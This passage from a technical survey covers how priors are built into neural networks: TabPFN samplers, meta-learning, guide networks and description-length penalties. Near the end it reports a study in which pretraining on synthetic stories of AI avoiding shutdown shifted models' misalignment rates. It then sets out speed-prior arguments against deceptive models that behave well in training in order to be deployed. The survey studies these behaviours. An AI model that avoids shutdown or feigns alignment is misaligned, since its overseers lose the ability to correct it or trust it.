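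These speeds exclude the initial training, which *α-PFN* (2026) reports takes about a day on one graphics processor and is done once for all later uses. The paper applies the method to choosing experiments, where the aim is to find the input with the highest output in as few trials as possible. Because the designer simulates the functions, their highest points are available as training targets. A network can therefore learn to estimate how much each possible trial would reveal about the highest point. Using the network sped up this calculation by more than 50 times in some tests.

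The method can also return more than predictions. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, trained transformers to produce samples from the posterior over a statistical model's parameters. The samples were similar in quality to those from Markov chains and variational methods. *Universal priors* (2026) trained a transformer on a prior over priors, for problems where the distribution of the unknown quantities is itself unknown. The transformer's estimates were very close to the exact solution in small cases that have one.

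### Priors for tables

The most widely used prior-data fitted networks predict one column of a table from the others. Designers can write a program that generates plausible tables, though nobody can write down a formula for what a typical table looks like. TabPFN, the first of these systems, trained on about 130 million artificial datasets, according to *TabClustPFN* (2026). TabPFN's sampler mixed random causal models with random neural networks.

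Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report from the company that develops TabPFN, describes how its sampler makes a table:

1. Choose the number of rows and columns.
2. Draw a random graph whose arrows show which variables influence which, with no loops.
3. Fill in the variables that have no causes with random values. Then follow the arrows, computing each remaining variable from its causes with a random function and some noise.
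4. Choose some variables as the visible columns and one as the target.
5. Modify the finished table to make it look more like real data.

Causal models produce relationships that a plain random function from inputs to labels would miss. Suppose that in the graph, a disease causes a fever, and age influences both. If the sampler picks the disease as the target, the fever column is an effect of the target. If it leaves age out of the table, disease and fever have a hidden common cause. Real tables often contain both patterns.

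Changes to the sampler can correct specific weaknesses. TabPFN-2.5 did poorly on rapidly oscillating functions. Prior Labs added better oscillating functions to the next sampler, and TabPFN-3 handled them well. The same sampler draws some test rows from outside the range of the training rows, which teaches the network to extrapolate. Other groups have added decision trees to the mixture to produce sharper boundaries between classes.

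| Version | Year | Largest tables | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2023 | 1,000 rows, 100 columns | Random causal models and random networks |
| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 10,000 rows, 500 columns | Missing values, irrelevant columns and outliers in the prior |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 rows, 2,000 columns | Deeper network |
| TabPFN-3 | 2026 | 1,000,000 rows with 200 columns, or 100,000 with 2,000 | Time, location and shifting distributions in the prior; new architecture |
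| TabPFN-3.5 | 2026 | 1,000,000 rows, 6,000 columns | Grouped rows, wide tables and columns with many categories in the prior; wider network |

### How well the table models predict

For decades, the standard method for predicting from tables was an ensemble of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. TabPFN-2.5 matched ensembles that other software had tuned for four hours. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets, TabPFN-3 beat tuned versions of the three leading tree methods in about 80% of comparisons, and it beat AutoGluon, a system that combines many models over four hours, in 56%.

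TabICLv2, an open model released in February 2026, is one of TabPFN's strongest competitors. TabPFN-3 adapts its architecture, and the sampler for TabPFN-3.5 borrows ideas from TabICLv2's prior. In a test with up to 100 classes, where 1 is the best possible score, TabPFN-3 scored 1.00, TabICLv2 0.89 and TabPFN-2.5 0.83. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the model beat TabICLv2 in 80% of comparisons on TALENT, a collection of 300 datasets. On TabArena, TabPFN-3.5 was 84 Elo points ahead of Google's TabFM, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 62% of comparisons.

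A harder benchmark, BeyondArena, includes tables whose test rows come from a later period than the training rows or from a new group, such as a different hospital. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall, but tuned conventional networks still led on grouped data, time-split data and the largest tables. TabPFN-3.5 matched the best competitors on grouped and time-split tables with up to 100,000 rows.

These scores show that the systems predict well, but not how much the prior contributes. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) points out that TabPFN v2 changed its prior and its architecture together, so nobody can attribute the gains to the prior alone. The same is true of TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5. TabPFN-3 also averages its predictions over several transformed copies of each table and offers an optional temperature adjustment. A temperature chosen to improve calibration, like a sharpened posterior, can move predictions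 away from what the stated prior implies.

Some systems train on real tables. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites one competitive model trained on real datasets and another that improved TabPFN v2 by continuing its training on real data. The proof still holds if the sampler picks tables from a collection, but the collection then determines the prior, which no one has stated as a belief.

A network trained on tables sampled from a prior works well on a real table to the extent that the real table resembles the sampled ones, as *Seldon TFM family* (2026) notes. The same applies to its error bars. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) ties TabPFN's uncertainty closely to its designed prior, because training rewards the confidence levels that are right for artificial tables.

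### Causal effects that the data cannot settle

Simulated data can also include answers that no real dataset contains. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes networks that estimate a treatment's effect from records of who received it and how each patient fared. Nobody can observe how a treated patient would have fared without treatment, but the sampler can compute both outcomes, so the network can learn to predict the missing one.

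Different causal models can produce the same distribution of records. Suppose that in 90% of the sampler's worlds a treatment raises the recovery rate by 30 percentage points. In the other 10% it does nothing, but patients with milder illness recover more often and are more likely to choose treatment. If the records omit severity and have the same distribution in both kinds of world, no amount of data can change the nine-to-one odds. The network's best estimate of the effect stays at 27 points whether it sees a hundred records or a million.

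Designers often avoid this by sampling only worlds in which the effect can be recovered from the records. Stith and colleagues list the usual assumptions. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment must not depend on how they would respond. Every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving each treatment. One patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome, and the treatment must not have hidden versions with different effects. In the example, a network trained only on such worlds would estimate the effect at 30 points with high confidence, even if severity explained the whole difference. The first assumption can't be tested in practice, so the estimate depends on the designer's choice to sample only worlds where it holds. This is the same problem as f(1,1), with a missing outcome that nobody will ever observe.

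### Learning from random programs

The same method can approximate Solomonoff's prior. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, generated random programs, ran them, and trained networks to predict each symbol of the output from the symbols before it. The program takes the place of the function, and the output so far takes the place of the dataset. By the proof above, the best predictor averages over all programs consistent with the output so far, weighted by their posterior probability.

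The exact prior would require programs of unlimited length and running time. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead limited each program to 1,000 steps and 200 memory cells, and each output to 256 symbols. The sampled programs were in BrainPhoque, a seven-instruction language they adapted from an existing minimal language so that every sampled program would be valid.

Most random programs produce nothing interesting, so they also changed the probabilities with which the sampler chose instructions, which raised the share of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They prove that the ideal, unlimited prior remains universal after this change under three mild conditions: the distribution over programs must be computable, every finite beginning of a program must have positive probability, and that probability must shrink to zero as the beginning grows longer. The new prior then equals Solomonoff's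 prior for some other universal machine. A designer can therefore favour useful programs without excluding any computable pattern, but the choice of which programs to favour matters as much as the choice of machine.

They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences. The largest transformer had only six layers. They tested the approach on three sources of data:

- In the first, the probability of each bit depended on a variable number of preceding bits. An exact Bayesian predictor exists for this source. The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM, a recurrent network with a longer-lasting memory, came close.
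- The second consisted of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The largest transformer did best.
- For the random programs there was no exact predictor to compare with. Larger networks generally had lower loss, and outputs from longer programs were harder to predict.

For data generated by random programs, Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks' loss with an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's ideal predictor. They took the program behind each output, removed its useless instructions, and calculated the log loss of a predictor that gives the output only the shortened program's prior probability. All the networks did better than this limit, even though they never saw the programs. But the ideal predictor also counts the probability of every other program with the same output, so its loss could be much lower than the limit. The result therefore shows that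 the networks learned real patterns, but they may still predict much worse than the ideal predictor.

Transformers trained on random programs became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs transferred best to the source with variable memory. The transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the length they had trained on, while LSTMs did better. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that random programs may not resemble the tasks people care about, and that their experiments cannot guarantee universal prediction.

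### Small average errors and rare tasks

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites an argument by Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's method. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask what survives if a network's average log loss is within η bits of the exact Bayesian predictor's. Averaged over tasks drawn from the training prior, the extra squared error is at most 0.69η. For a single task with prior probability w, the total squared error can be as large as a constant times

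log₂(1/w) + η/w

The first term is the usual error from learning which task it is. The second can be very large. Suppose the beginning of a bit sequence has probability one in a million under the prior. A network that guesses blindly for the next 10,000 bits after that beginning adds at most 0.01 bits to its average loss. But on a deterministic task that always begins this way, those guesses have a total squared error of 5,000. The exact predictor's total error on a task with a prior probability of one in a million would be at most about 20.

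No computable predictor can keep η finite for the full Solomonoff prior. Given any such predictor, one can compute a sequence in which the next bit is always the one the predictor considers less likely, so its errors on that sequence never stop. If η were finite, Li and Teng's bound would make those errors finite too. A capped prior over programs avoids this obstacle, but rare tasks remain a risk.

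Li and Teng suggest drawing important tasks more often. If a fraction λ of the training sequences comes from a chosen family of tasks, the error on that family depends on η/λ, however rare the family was before. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this term falls to 0.1. But drawing these tasks more often also changes the prior. Adding strongly biased coins to a Beta(10, 10) sampler helps the network after ten heads in a row but changes the correct answer after seven heads, as the mixture of the two coin samplers did.

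### What the architecture contributes

The proof holds for any network that can represent the posterior predictive distribution, but it does not show which networks can. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) gives explicit weights that let a transformer represent this distribution for Gaussian processes.

The formulas for the posterior mean and variance both contain the inverse of the matrix K + σ²I. Attention can approximate the mean and variance in steps, though it cannot invert a matrix directly. Each layer compares the current estimate with the data and corrects it using a sum over the examples weighted by the kernel values. A small final network then converts the mean and variance into probabilities for the bins.

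Take the earlier example of an unknown constant with prior variance 1, observed once as 2 with noise variance 1. With a step size of 0.25, each layer performs the update

u ← 0.75u + 0.25(2 − u)

The estimate starts at 0 and becomes 0.5, 0.75, then 0.875, approaching the exact posterior mean of 1. The error halves with each layer and is about 0.001 after ten. Kang and colleagues prove that, in general, the error shrinks exponentially with depth, at a rate that depends on the data. In their experiments, transformers trained in the ordinary way also became more accurate with more layers and finer bins, but this does not show that they had learned the same algorithm.

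The construction also explains why a network may fail on datasets larger than those it trained on. If n examples share one input, the sum over examples grows in proportion to n. With noise variance 1 and a step size of 0.1, the updates converge for up to 18 examples. With 50, each correction overshoots by more than the last. Normalised attention, whose weights add up to 1, prevents this growth. In the experiments, networks without normalisation failed outside their training range, while normalised ones remained stable. Much larger datasets were still harder, but extra depth helped.

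Kang and colleagues also compared a trained network with a Gaussian process on house prices in Sacramento. Their predictions agreed closely except in areas with no nearby houses in the data. The prior matters most in those areas, so agreement elsewhere is weak evidence that a network has learned the prior.

Standard attention also performs poorly when there are many input variables. It combines each example's input and label before measuring similarity, so two examples can appear close because their labels match. In a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, similarity depends only on the inputs, and the labels enter the mean through a weighted sum. *Decoupled-Value Attention for Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Sharma, Singh and Pareek, 2025) builds this separation into the attention step. This change cut the validation loss by more than half with five and ten input variables, and the method worked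 with up to 64 on an electrical power grid problem. The attention rule mattered more than the type of network, since convolutional and recurrent networks that used it performed about as well as transformers.

The gain comes from building part of the target prior into the architecture. If the lengthscale is unknown, labels that change quickly between neighbouring inputs suggest that it is short. The similarity between two inputs should then depend on their labels too, and Sharma and colleagues list the absence of such cues as the limitation of their method. A designer who later gives the sampler a wider range of kernels may therefore also have to change the attention rule.

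## Storing the prior in the starting weights or copying it from another network

A designer can store the prior in a network's starting weights and then train the network on real data in the ordinary way, whereas a prior-data fitted network keeps its weights fixed on real data. The designer looks for starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent bring the network close to the answer a Bayesian with the target prior would give.

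Take the earlier unknown constant with prior mean 0 and variance 1, observed once as 2 with noise variance 1. The exact posterior mean is 1. Suppose a network has a single weight w, which is also its prediction, and minimises half the squared error with a step size of 0.5:

w ← w + 0.5(2 − w)

Training starts from the prior mean, w = 0, and the first step gives exactly 1. The next two steps give 1.5 and 1.75, the posterior means under priors with variances 3 and 7. The starting weight therefore sets the prior's mean, and the size and number of the steps determine its variance. Training to convergence gives 2, and the prior no longer affects the result.

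The right number of steps also depends on the amount of data. With four observations that average 2, one step on the average loss again gives 1, but the exact posterior mean is now 1.6.

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, describe how, in linear regression with squared error, k steps of gradient descent from starting weights θ reach the most probable weights given the training data and a Gaussian prior centred on θ. The covariance of this prior depends on k, the step size and the training inputs. In networks with hidden layers, stopping early still acts as an implicit prior, but the resulting weights need not be the most probable ones under the posterior.

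### Learning the starting weights

Finn, Abbeel and Levine published the best-known method for finding a good start, model-agnostic meta-learning or MAML, in 2017. An inner loop trains on one task, and an outer loop improves the start:

1. Draw a task from the target prior, then draw a training set and a test set for it.
2. Copy the starting weights θ and train the copy on the training set. With a single step of size α, the copy's weights become φ = θ − α∇L_train(θ).
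3. Measure the copy's loss on the test set.
4. Discard the copy, and change θ slightly so that the same training would have ended with a lower test loss.

With one inner step, the gradient for changing θ is

(I − αH) ∇L_test(φ)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at θ. The factor in brackets accounts for the effect of the start on the training step. Some versions leave out H to save computation.

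In the one-weight example, if the constants came from a Gaussian with mean 3, the outer loop would move the starting weight to 3. This weight cannot also store the prior's variance. If the variance were 4, the best single step would cover 80% of the distance to the observation, so the designer would have to raise the step size to 0.8. A network with several layers is more flexible, because its starting weights also affect how quickly different parts of the function change during training.

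### A simplicity prior over languages

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used MAML to give a network a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. Their program builds each rule at random from a few operations, such as joining two expressions, choosing between them or repeating one. Repeating AB can mean placing copies end to end (AB, ABAB, ABABAB, ...) or inserting each new copy in the middle of the string (AB, AABB, AAABBB, ...). Another operation makes one part of a string depend on another, for instance by copying it. Rules that use fewer operations are more probable, so this is a simplicity prior.

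They modelled their approach on a Bayesian language learner by Yang and Piantadosi but could not reuse its prior. Of 10,000 languages sampled from that prior, 94.4% contained only one string. Such a prior can work well for comparing candidate rules, but it would waste most of the meta-training on one-string languages.

The network was an LSTM with two layers of 1,024 units, trained to predict each symbol of a string from the symbols before it. Meta-training used 25,000 languages. For each language, the inner loop trained the network on 1 to 20 batches of ten strings, and the outer loop measured its loss on another 1,000 strings. McCoy and Griffiths also tried transformers, but the method worked less well.

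They then trained the network on 56 new languages, using between one and 10,000 strings. Its score came close to the Bayesian learner's, while the same network with ordinary random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner. The network learned each language in at most two and a half minutes, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

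The Bayesian learner used a different prior from the network's target prior, because it did worse with McCoy and Griffiths' operations. The comparison therefore shows that the two systems need similar amounts of data, but not that the network matches the posterior given by its target prior.

The network could also learn from English, which was impractical for the Bayesian learner. McCoy and Griffiths used 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children. They replaced the input and output layers with randomly initialized ones, because the vocabulary grew from 10 symbols to 17,096. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between. With the full text, meta-training lowered perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.67. With a smaller network and one thirty-second of the text, it lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2.

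The clearest effect on grammar was in sentences with repeated structures, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". The meta-trained network handled deep repetition better in most of 12 tests, as one would expect from a prior that includes repetition. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on the 2025 journal version, disputes that the simulations show rapid learning of English. The results on the full text provide little evidence of rapid learning, since an ordinary network did almost as well. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, applied the approach to learning concepts from a few examples.

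### What the starting weights contain

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that the final training minimises an ordinary loss with no prior in it. The linear case shows that the starting weights and the number of steps can still act together as a prior, but the result then depends on when training stops. McCoy and Griffiths made six passes through the data when training on ten strings and 15 when training on 100. When Well and colleagues made 55 passes, the training loss kept falling while the test loss rose, most clearly for languages with many possible strings. Exact Bayesian predictions do not get worse with more computation. A designer using this method therefore has to treat the stopping point as part of the prior.

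Their other objection is that the score considers only the 25 most probable strings. They trained one of the published networks on 1,000 strings from the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on. It got a perfect score, but it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As. The Bayesian learner had found the exact rule, which works for any length. Only about one in five million strings in this language has more than 38 As, so the average loss hardly reflects the network's failures, but these failures matter a great deal to a designer who wants the network to learn the rule itself.

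Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, tested whether meta-training gives a network the prior from which its training languages were sampled. They built 5,000 languages with description lengths spread evenly from 0 to 100 bits, then sampled them with a preference for either simple or complex ones. Networks meta-trained with either preference learned new languages about equally well. If they had acquired the prior, those trained with a preference for complex languages should have been worse at learning simple rules.

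Meta-training on a single language could help as much as meta-training on all 5,000. One such language consisted of the strings ABC, AABBCC, AAABBBCCC and so on, with the symbols reassigned at random in each inner loop. A Bayesian learner whose prior contained only this pattern could not learn any other pattern.

Goodale and colleagues propose that meta-training leaves useful mechanisms in the weights, such as a counter, which later training can reuse. In support, they found that the same meta-training did not help GRUs, which are recurrent networks similar to LSTMs but unable to count in this way. This evidence is indirect, because they did not look for a counter inside the LSTMs. If they are right, meta-training can make learning faster without the designer controlling how probable each function is.

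### Learning a distribution over weights

A single set of starting weights produces one trained network and no measure of its uncertainty. In *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) instead learn a prior distribution over weights from a collection of related datasets. This suits a designer who has many examples of the kind of function they expect but cannot describe it in a formula or a program.

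Their weight prior is Gaussian, with correlations between the weights that enter the same unit. To update it on a dataset, they work through the network one layer at a time. A helper network converts each example into an invented target value and a noise level for every unit in the layer. Each unit then becomes an ordinary linear regression with an exact posterior. If the unit's weights have prior mean μ and covariance Σ, their posterior covariance S and mean m are given by

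S⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ + ΦᵀΛΦ

m = S(Σ⁻¹μ + ΦᵀΛy)

where Φ holds the layer's inputs, y holds the invented targets, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of one over each noise variance. The method draws weights from this posterior, uses them to compute the next layer's inputs, and repeats the calculation there. The last layer can use the real labels. Training adjusts the prior and the helper networks together to predict held-out examples well and to raise the evidence lower bound.

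Functions drawn from the learned priors, including sawtooth waves and functions that jump between two values, were almost indistinguishable from the originals. A version trained on handwritten digits produced many recognisable digits. Gaussian weight priors can therefore induce priors over functions that are very different from Gaussian processes, if someone can find the right means and correlations.

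Rochussen and Fortuin then asked whether accurate inference still matters when the prior suits the problem. They compared six inference methods on three kinds of synthetic function and on rainfall around Switzerland, with all Swiss observations removed. The learned prior almost always gave better predictions than a standard one. But the inference methods still differed considerably under the same learned prior, so a good prior did not make up for poor inference. Rochussen and Fortuin trained the priors together with their own inference method, which may have given that method an advantage.

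A prior learned from only a few datasets can overfit. In one test, Rochussen and Fortuin predicted the age of abalone, a type of shellfish. They learned the prior from one dataset of males and one of females, then tested it on infants. Learning 80% of the prior and fixing the rest at standard values worked better than learning all of it.

### Copying the bias of another network

Sometimes a designer knows of a network with a suitable inductive bias but wants to train a different one. Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, use the first network as a guide whose weights never change. The second network, the learner, minimises

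task loss + Σ [1 − CKA(R, R′)]

The sum runs over matched pairs of layers, and R and R′ hold the activations of the learner and the guide on the same batch of inputs. CKA, or centred kernel alignment, measures whether the two layers treat the same inputs as similar. After subtracting each unit's average over the batch, let K = RRᵀ and L = R′R′ᵀ. These matrices contain the dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs. Then

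CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) tr(LL))

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. Suppose each layer has one unit, and the guide's activations for four images are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the learner's are 3, 3, −3 and −3, CKA is 1. If they are 1, −1, 1 and −1, CKA is 0. The layers can have different widths, because K and L have one row and one column per input.

The guide can even be untrained. In a wide untrained network, the dot products between activations are close to a multiple of the kernel in the Gaussian process limit. Guidance then pushes the learner towards the similarities between inputs that the guide's architecture produces before training.

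The experiments paired learners with guides better suited to each task. A ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcut connections that skip layers. The image scores measure how often the correct class was among the network's top five guesses out of 1,000 classes.

| Task | Learner | Guide | Learner alone | With untrained guide | With trained guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 50-layer fully connected network | ResNet-18 | 1.7% | 13.1% | 7.5% |
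| Classifying images | Wide, shallow fully connected network | ResNet-18 | 34.1% | 39.5% | 43.0% |
| Classifying images | Deep convolutional network without shortcuts | ResNet-50 | 70.0% | 68.2% | 78.9% |
| Copying number sequences | Recurrent network | Transformer | 14.4% | 42.6% | 23.3% |
| Parity of up to 50 bits | Transformer | Recurrent network | 72.0% | 70.4% | 78.5% |
| Predicting text (perplexity, lower is better) | Recurrent network | Transformer | 69.2 | 59.6 | 40.0 |

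Trained guides helped in all six cases and untrained guides in four, but the trained guides had also learned about the task. The untrained ResNet-18 scored only 0.24% on images, so there were no useful answers to copy from it.

Some of the gain may come from easier optimisation, because matching every layer gives the early layers a direct training signal, which otherwise has to pass back through up to 50 layers. But there is also evidence that the learner takes on the guide's bias. Subramaniam and colleagues trained two copies of the deep fully connected network, one guided by a ResNet and the other by a transformer for images. After correcting for accuracy, they found that the two copies agreed about as much as the two guides did.

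Guidance may also reveal better starting weights. When the researchers removed the guide after only 150 steps, the deep fully connected network still avoided its usual overfitting. They suggest that good starting weights exist for this network, though they have not found a way to construct them directly.

Guidance lets the designer avoid writing down a prior, but it doesn't produce one. The designer has to find a guide network with the right bias, and the choice of inputs matters, just as the choice of measurement inputs does.

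### Pretraining as an informal prior

Developers of large language models also store a prior in the starting weights. They first pretrain a model to predict a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Changing the pretraining text changes the weights that fine-tuning starts from.

Unlike MAML, ordinary pretraining does not measure how well the weights respond to further training. A network that McCoy and Griffiths only pretrained on their 25,000 languages did much worse than one trained with MAML's two loops. Pretraining text is also harder to inspect than an explicit prior. A 21-kilobyte program generated all of their languages, while a large language model typically trains on hundreds of gigabytes of text.

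In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI systems affects how a model later behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). One model received ordinary web text, and another received the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more received ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

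The test asked each model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding shutdown. The artificial documents covered the same scenarios as the first set of questions but not the second. The figures show how often each model chose the misaligned action before fine-tuning:

| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
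|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added examples of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added examples of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Examples of aligned AI had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, whereas examples of misaligned AI had a small effect that did not. All four models then received the same fine-tuning, which included safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen examples of aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the first set, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding these examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

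Tice and colleagues trained each variant only once, and choosing between two written options is much easier than acting well over a long task. The forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* reports that Anthropic now trains its model Claude on documents that show an AI assistant doing the right thing in morally difficult situations.

Tice and colleagues define a model's "alignment prior" as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that it draws from when playing a given character. A prior over functions also covers how the model would respond to every other input, so two models with the same misalignment rate on these questions could react differently to the same fine-tuning. The experiments do not test whether fine-tuning updates a prior by Bayes' rule, and two of their results do not fit a simple Bayesian account.

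The model trained on misaligned examples started with a misalignment rate of 51%, compared with 45% for the model trained on ordinary text, but had the lower rate after identical fine-tuning. A Bayesian with only two hypotheses, aligned and misaligned, could not show this reversal, because the same evidence would multiply the odds of misalignment by the same factor for both models. A Bayesian with more hypotheses could, but then the misalignment rate alone would not describe the prior. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for fine-tuning to target.

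The order of the documents also mattered, whereas a Bayesian who treats documents as independent evidence reaches the same posterior in any order. Before fine-tuning, the artificial documents changed the models' behaviour more when they appeared only near the end of pretraining than when about ten times as many were spread throughout. After fine-tuning, the misalignment rate was 13.2% for the model that had seen aligned examples throughout and 15.2% for one that had seen them only in the last 1% of pretraining.

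## Penalising complex, slow or untested computation

Some priors are easy to score but hard to sample from or to encode in starting weights. A designer can add the score from such a prior to the training loss as a regulariser, which gives a higher loss to networks that are complex or slow, or that contain parts the training data never exercised. Adding this penalty follows exactly from Bayes' rule for circuits, but for ordinary networks it is only a loose analogy.

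### From a prior to a penalty

Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule for a circuit c gives

−log₂ p(c | D) = −log₂ p(D | c) − log₂ p(c) + log₂ p(D)

The first term on the right is the usual training loss, summed over the examples. The second is the penalty, and the third is the same for every circuit. The circuit with the lowest penalised loss therefore has the highest posterior probability. If the prior gives a circuit with g gates a score of 2^(−g), the penalty is one bit per gate.

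*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same sum as the length of a message. Alice and Bob both know the inputs, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels. She first sends a rule for predicting them, then whatever Bob needs to correct the predictions. A more complex rule takes longer to send but leaves less to correct. The minimum description length principle is to choose the rule that makes the whole message shortest.

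In the OR and XOR example, the smallest circuit for OR has one gate and the smallest for XOR has four. Suppose the penalty is one bit per gate and the first three outputs are certain, but each measurement of f(1,1) has a 20% chance of being wrong. A measurement of 0 adds 2.32 bits to the loss of OR and 0.32 bits to the loss of XOR. After one such measurement, OR has the lower total, 3.32 bits against 4.32 for XOR. After a second, XOR has the lower total, 4.64 bits against 5.64 for OR. Bayes' rule gives the same ranking, as the odds of OR against XOR start at 8:1 and become 2:1 after the first measurement and 1:2 after the second.

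The identity also determines the strength of the penalty. If the training loss is an average over n examples instead of a sum, the designer has to divide the penalty by n. Doubling the penalty replaces the score 2^(−g) with 4^(−g), so an engineer who tunes the penalty's strength on held-out data is changing the prior.

### Why the identity fails for ordinary networks

A prior over real-valued weights is a probability density. The two standard regularisers are the L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, and the L1 penalty, which adds up their absolute values. Each is the negative log density of a simple weight prior, a Gaussian for L2 and a more sharply peaked distribution for L1. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, point out that minimising a loss with such a penalty finds the most probable weights, which generally do not compute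 the most probable function.

Suppose a model always outputs the constant e^w, where w has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The most probable weight is 0, which gives the constant 1. But the density of the output peaks at 0.37, because equal steps in w produce smaller steps in the output when the output is small. Writing the same family of functions with a different formula can make any weight setting the optimum. Circuits don't have this problem, because renaming the circuits in a list leaves their probabilities unchanged.

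Qiu and colleagues correct for this with

log p(f_w) = log p(w) − ½ log det E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)]

where J(x) again holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, and the average runs over inputs that the designer chooses. In the example the correction is −w, which moves the peak to w = −1 and the constant to 0.37. In larger networks the correction can be infinite. It is enough for one hidden unit to have no effect on the output, because changing its incoming weights then changes nothing and the determinant is zero. Such a network gets an infinitely good score however badly it fits the data. With an approximation that avoids this, Qiu and colleagues often found about the same accuracy as with the ordinary penalty, though calibration tended to improve.

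Gradient descent also can't directly minimise the number of gates or connections, because that number changes only when a weight reaches exactly zero, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. L1 and L2 have slopes, but they measure the size of the weights instead of the complexity of the network. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight of 0.02234, which is smaller than 0.1 but takes more bits to write down, since it is 1,117/50,000 and 0.1 is 1/10. In principle, one very precise weight could store an entire dataset.

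They tested the difference on six simple languages, including matched brackets and a fragment of English. For each language, they started from a small recurrent network that already predicted it perfectly and kept optimising it under different penalties. Because description length has no usable gradient, they used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many networks and keeps the better ones. With a description-length penalty, the final test loss was at most 2% above the best possible value on every language. With L1 it was as much as 16% above, and with L2 as much as 21%. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) had found the same pattern in an LSTM, where the correct network was an optimum under description length but not under L1 or L2.

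The standard penalties also did badly with gradient descent. When training started from a nearly perfect network for matched brackets, L1 raised the excess test loss from 0.8% to 5.0%, and L2 raised it to 4.4%. Abudy and colleagues used only one penalty strength here, so a weaker penalty might have raised the loss less. Their own method takes a lot of computation. Each run of the genetic algorithm used 252 processor cores for up to two days, on tasks that need only very small networks.

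Shaw and colleagues looked for a description-length penalty that gradient descent can use. They let the weights cluster around a few values and train those values along with the network, so a network with many similar weights has a short description. They prove that for transformers with enough layers and a long enough input, the minimum of a penalty of this kind is within a constant of what the best program would achieve on any dataset.

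They then trained transformers to compute parity and tested them on longer sequences than those in the training data:

| Starting weights | Penalty | Bits to describe the network | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

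The penalty ranked the networks correctly, since the one that generalised had by far the lowest penalised loss. But training from random weights never came close to that loss. In a simpler test, Shaw and colleagues identified one possible cause. The clusters merged into one, whereas the solution set by hand used several narrow clusters and so had a much shorter description. A designer can therefore choose a penalty with the right minimum and still get a network that is extremely improbable under the prior.

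### Arguments over speed priors

Interest in penalising computation time comes mostly from alignment research, where the main worry is a deceptive model. Such a model has a different goal from the one its developers intended but behaves well during training so that they will deploy it. Hubinger sets out the case for a penalty in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. A deceptive model has to do its task and also work out that behaving well serves its own goal. An honest model can skip the second step, so a strong enough penalty on computation should favour it.

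A similar argument applies to a model that answers questions. A model that predicts what a human would say has to simulate the human's reasoning for every question, whereas an honest model can report what it has already worked out. Hubinger calls this argument fragile, because it requires the simulation to be so hard that the model can't always get it right on the training data.

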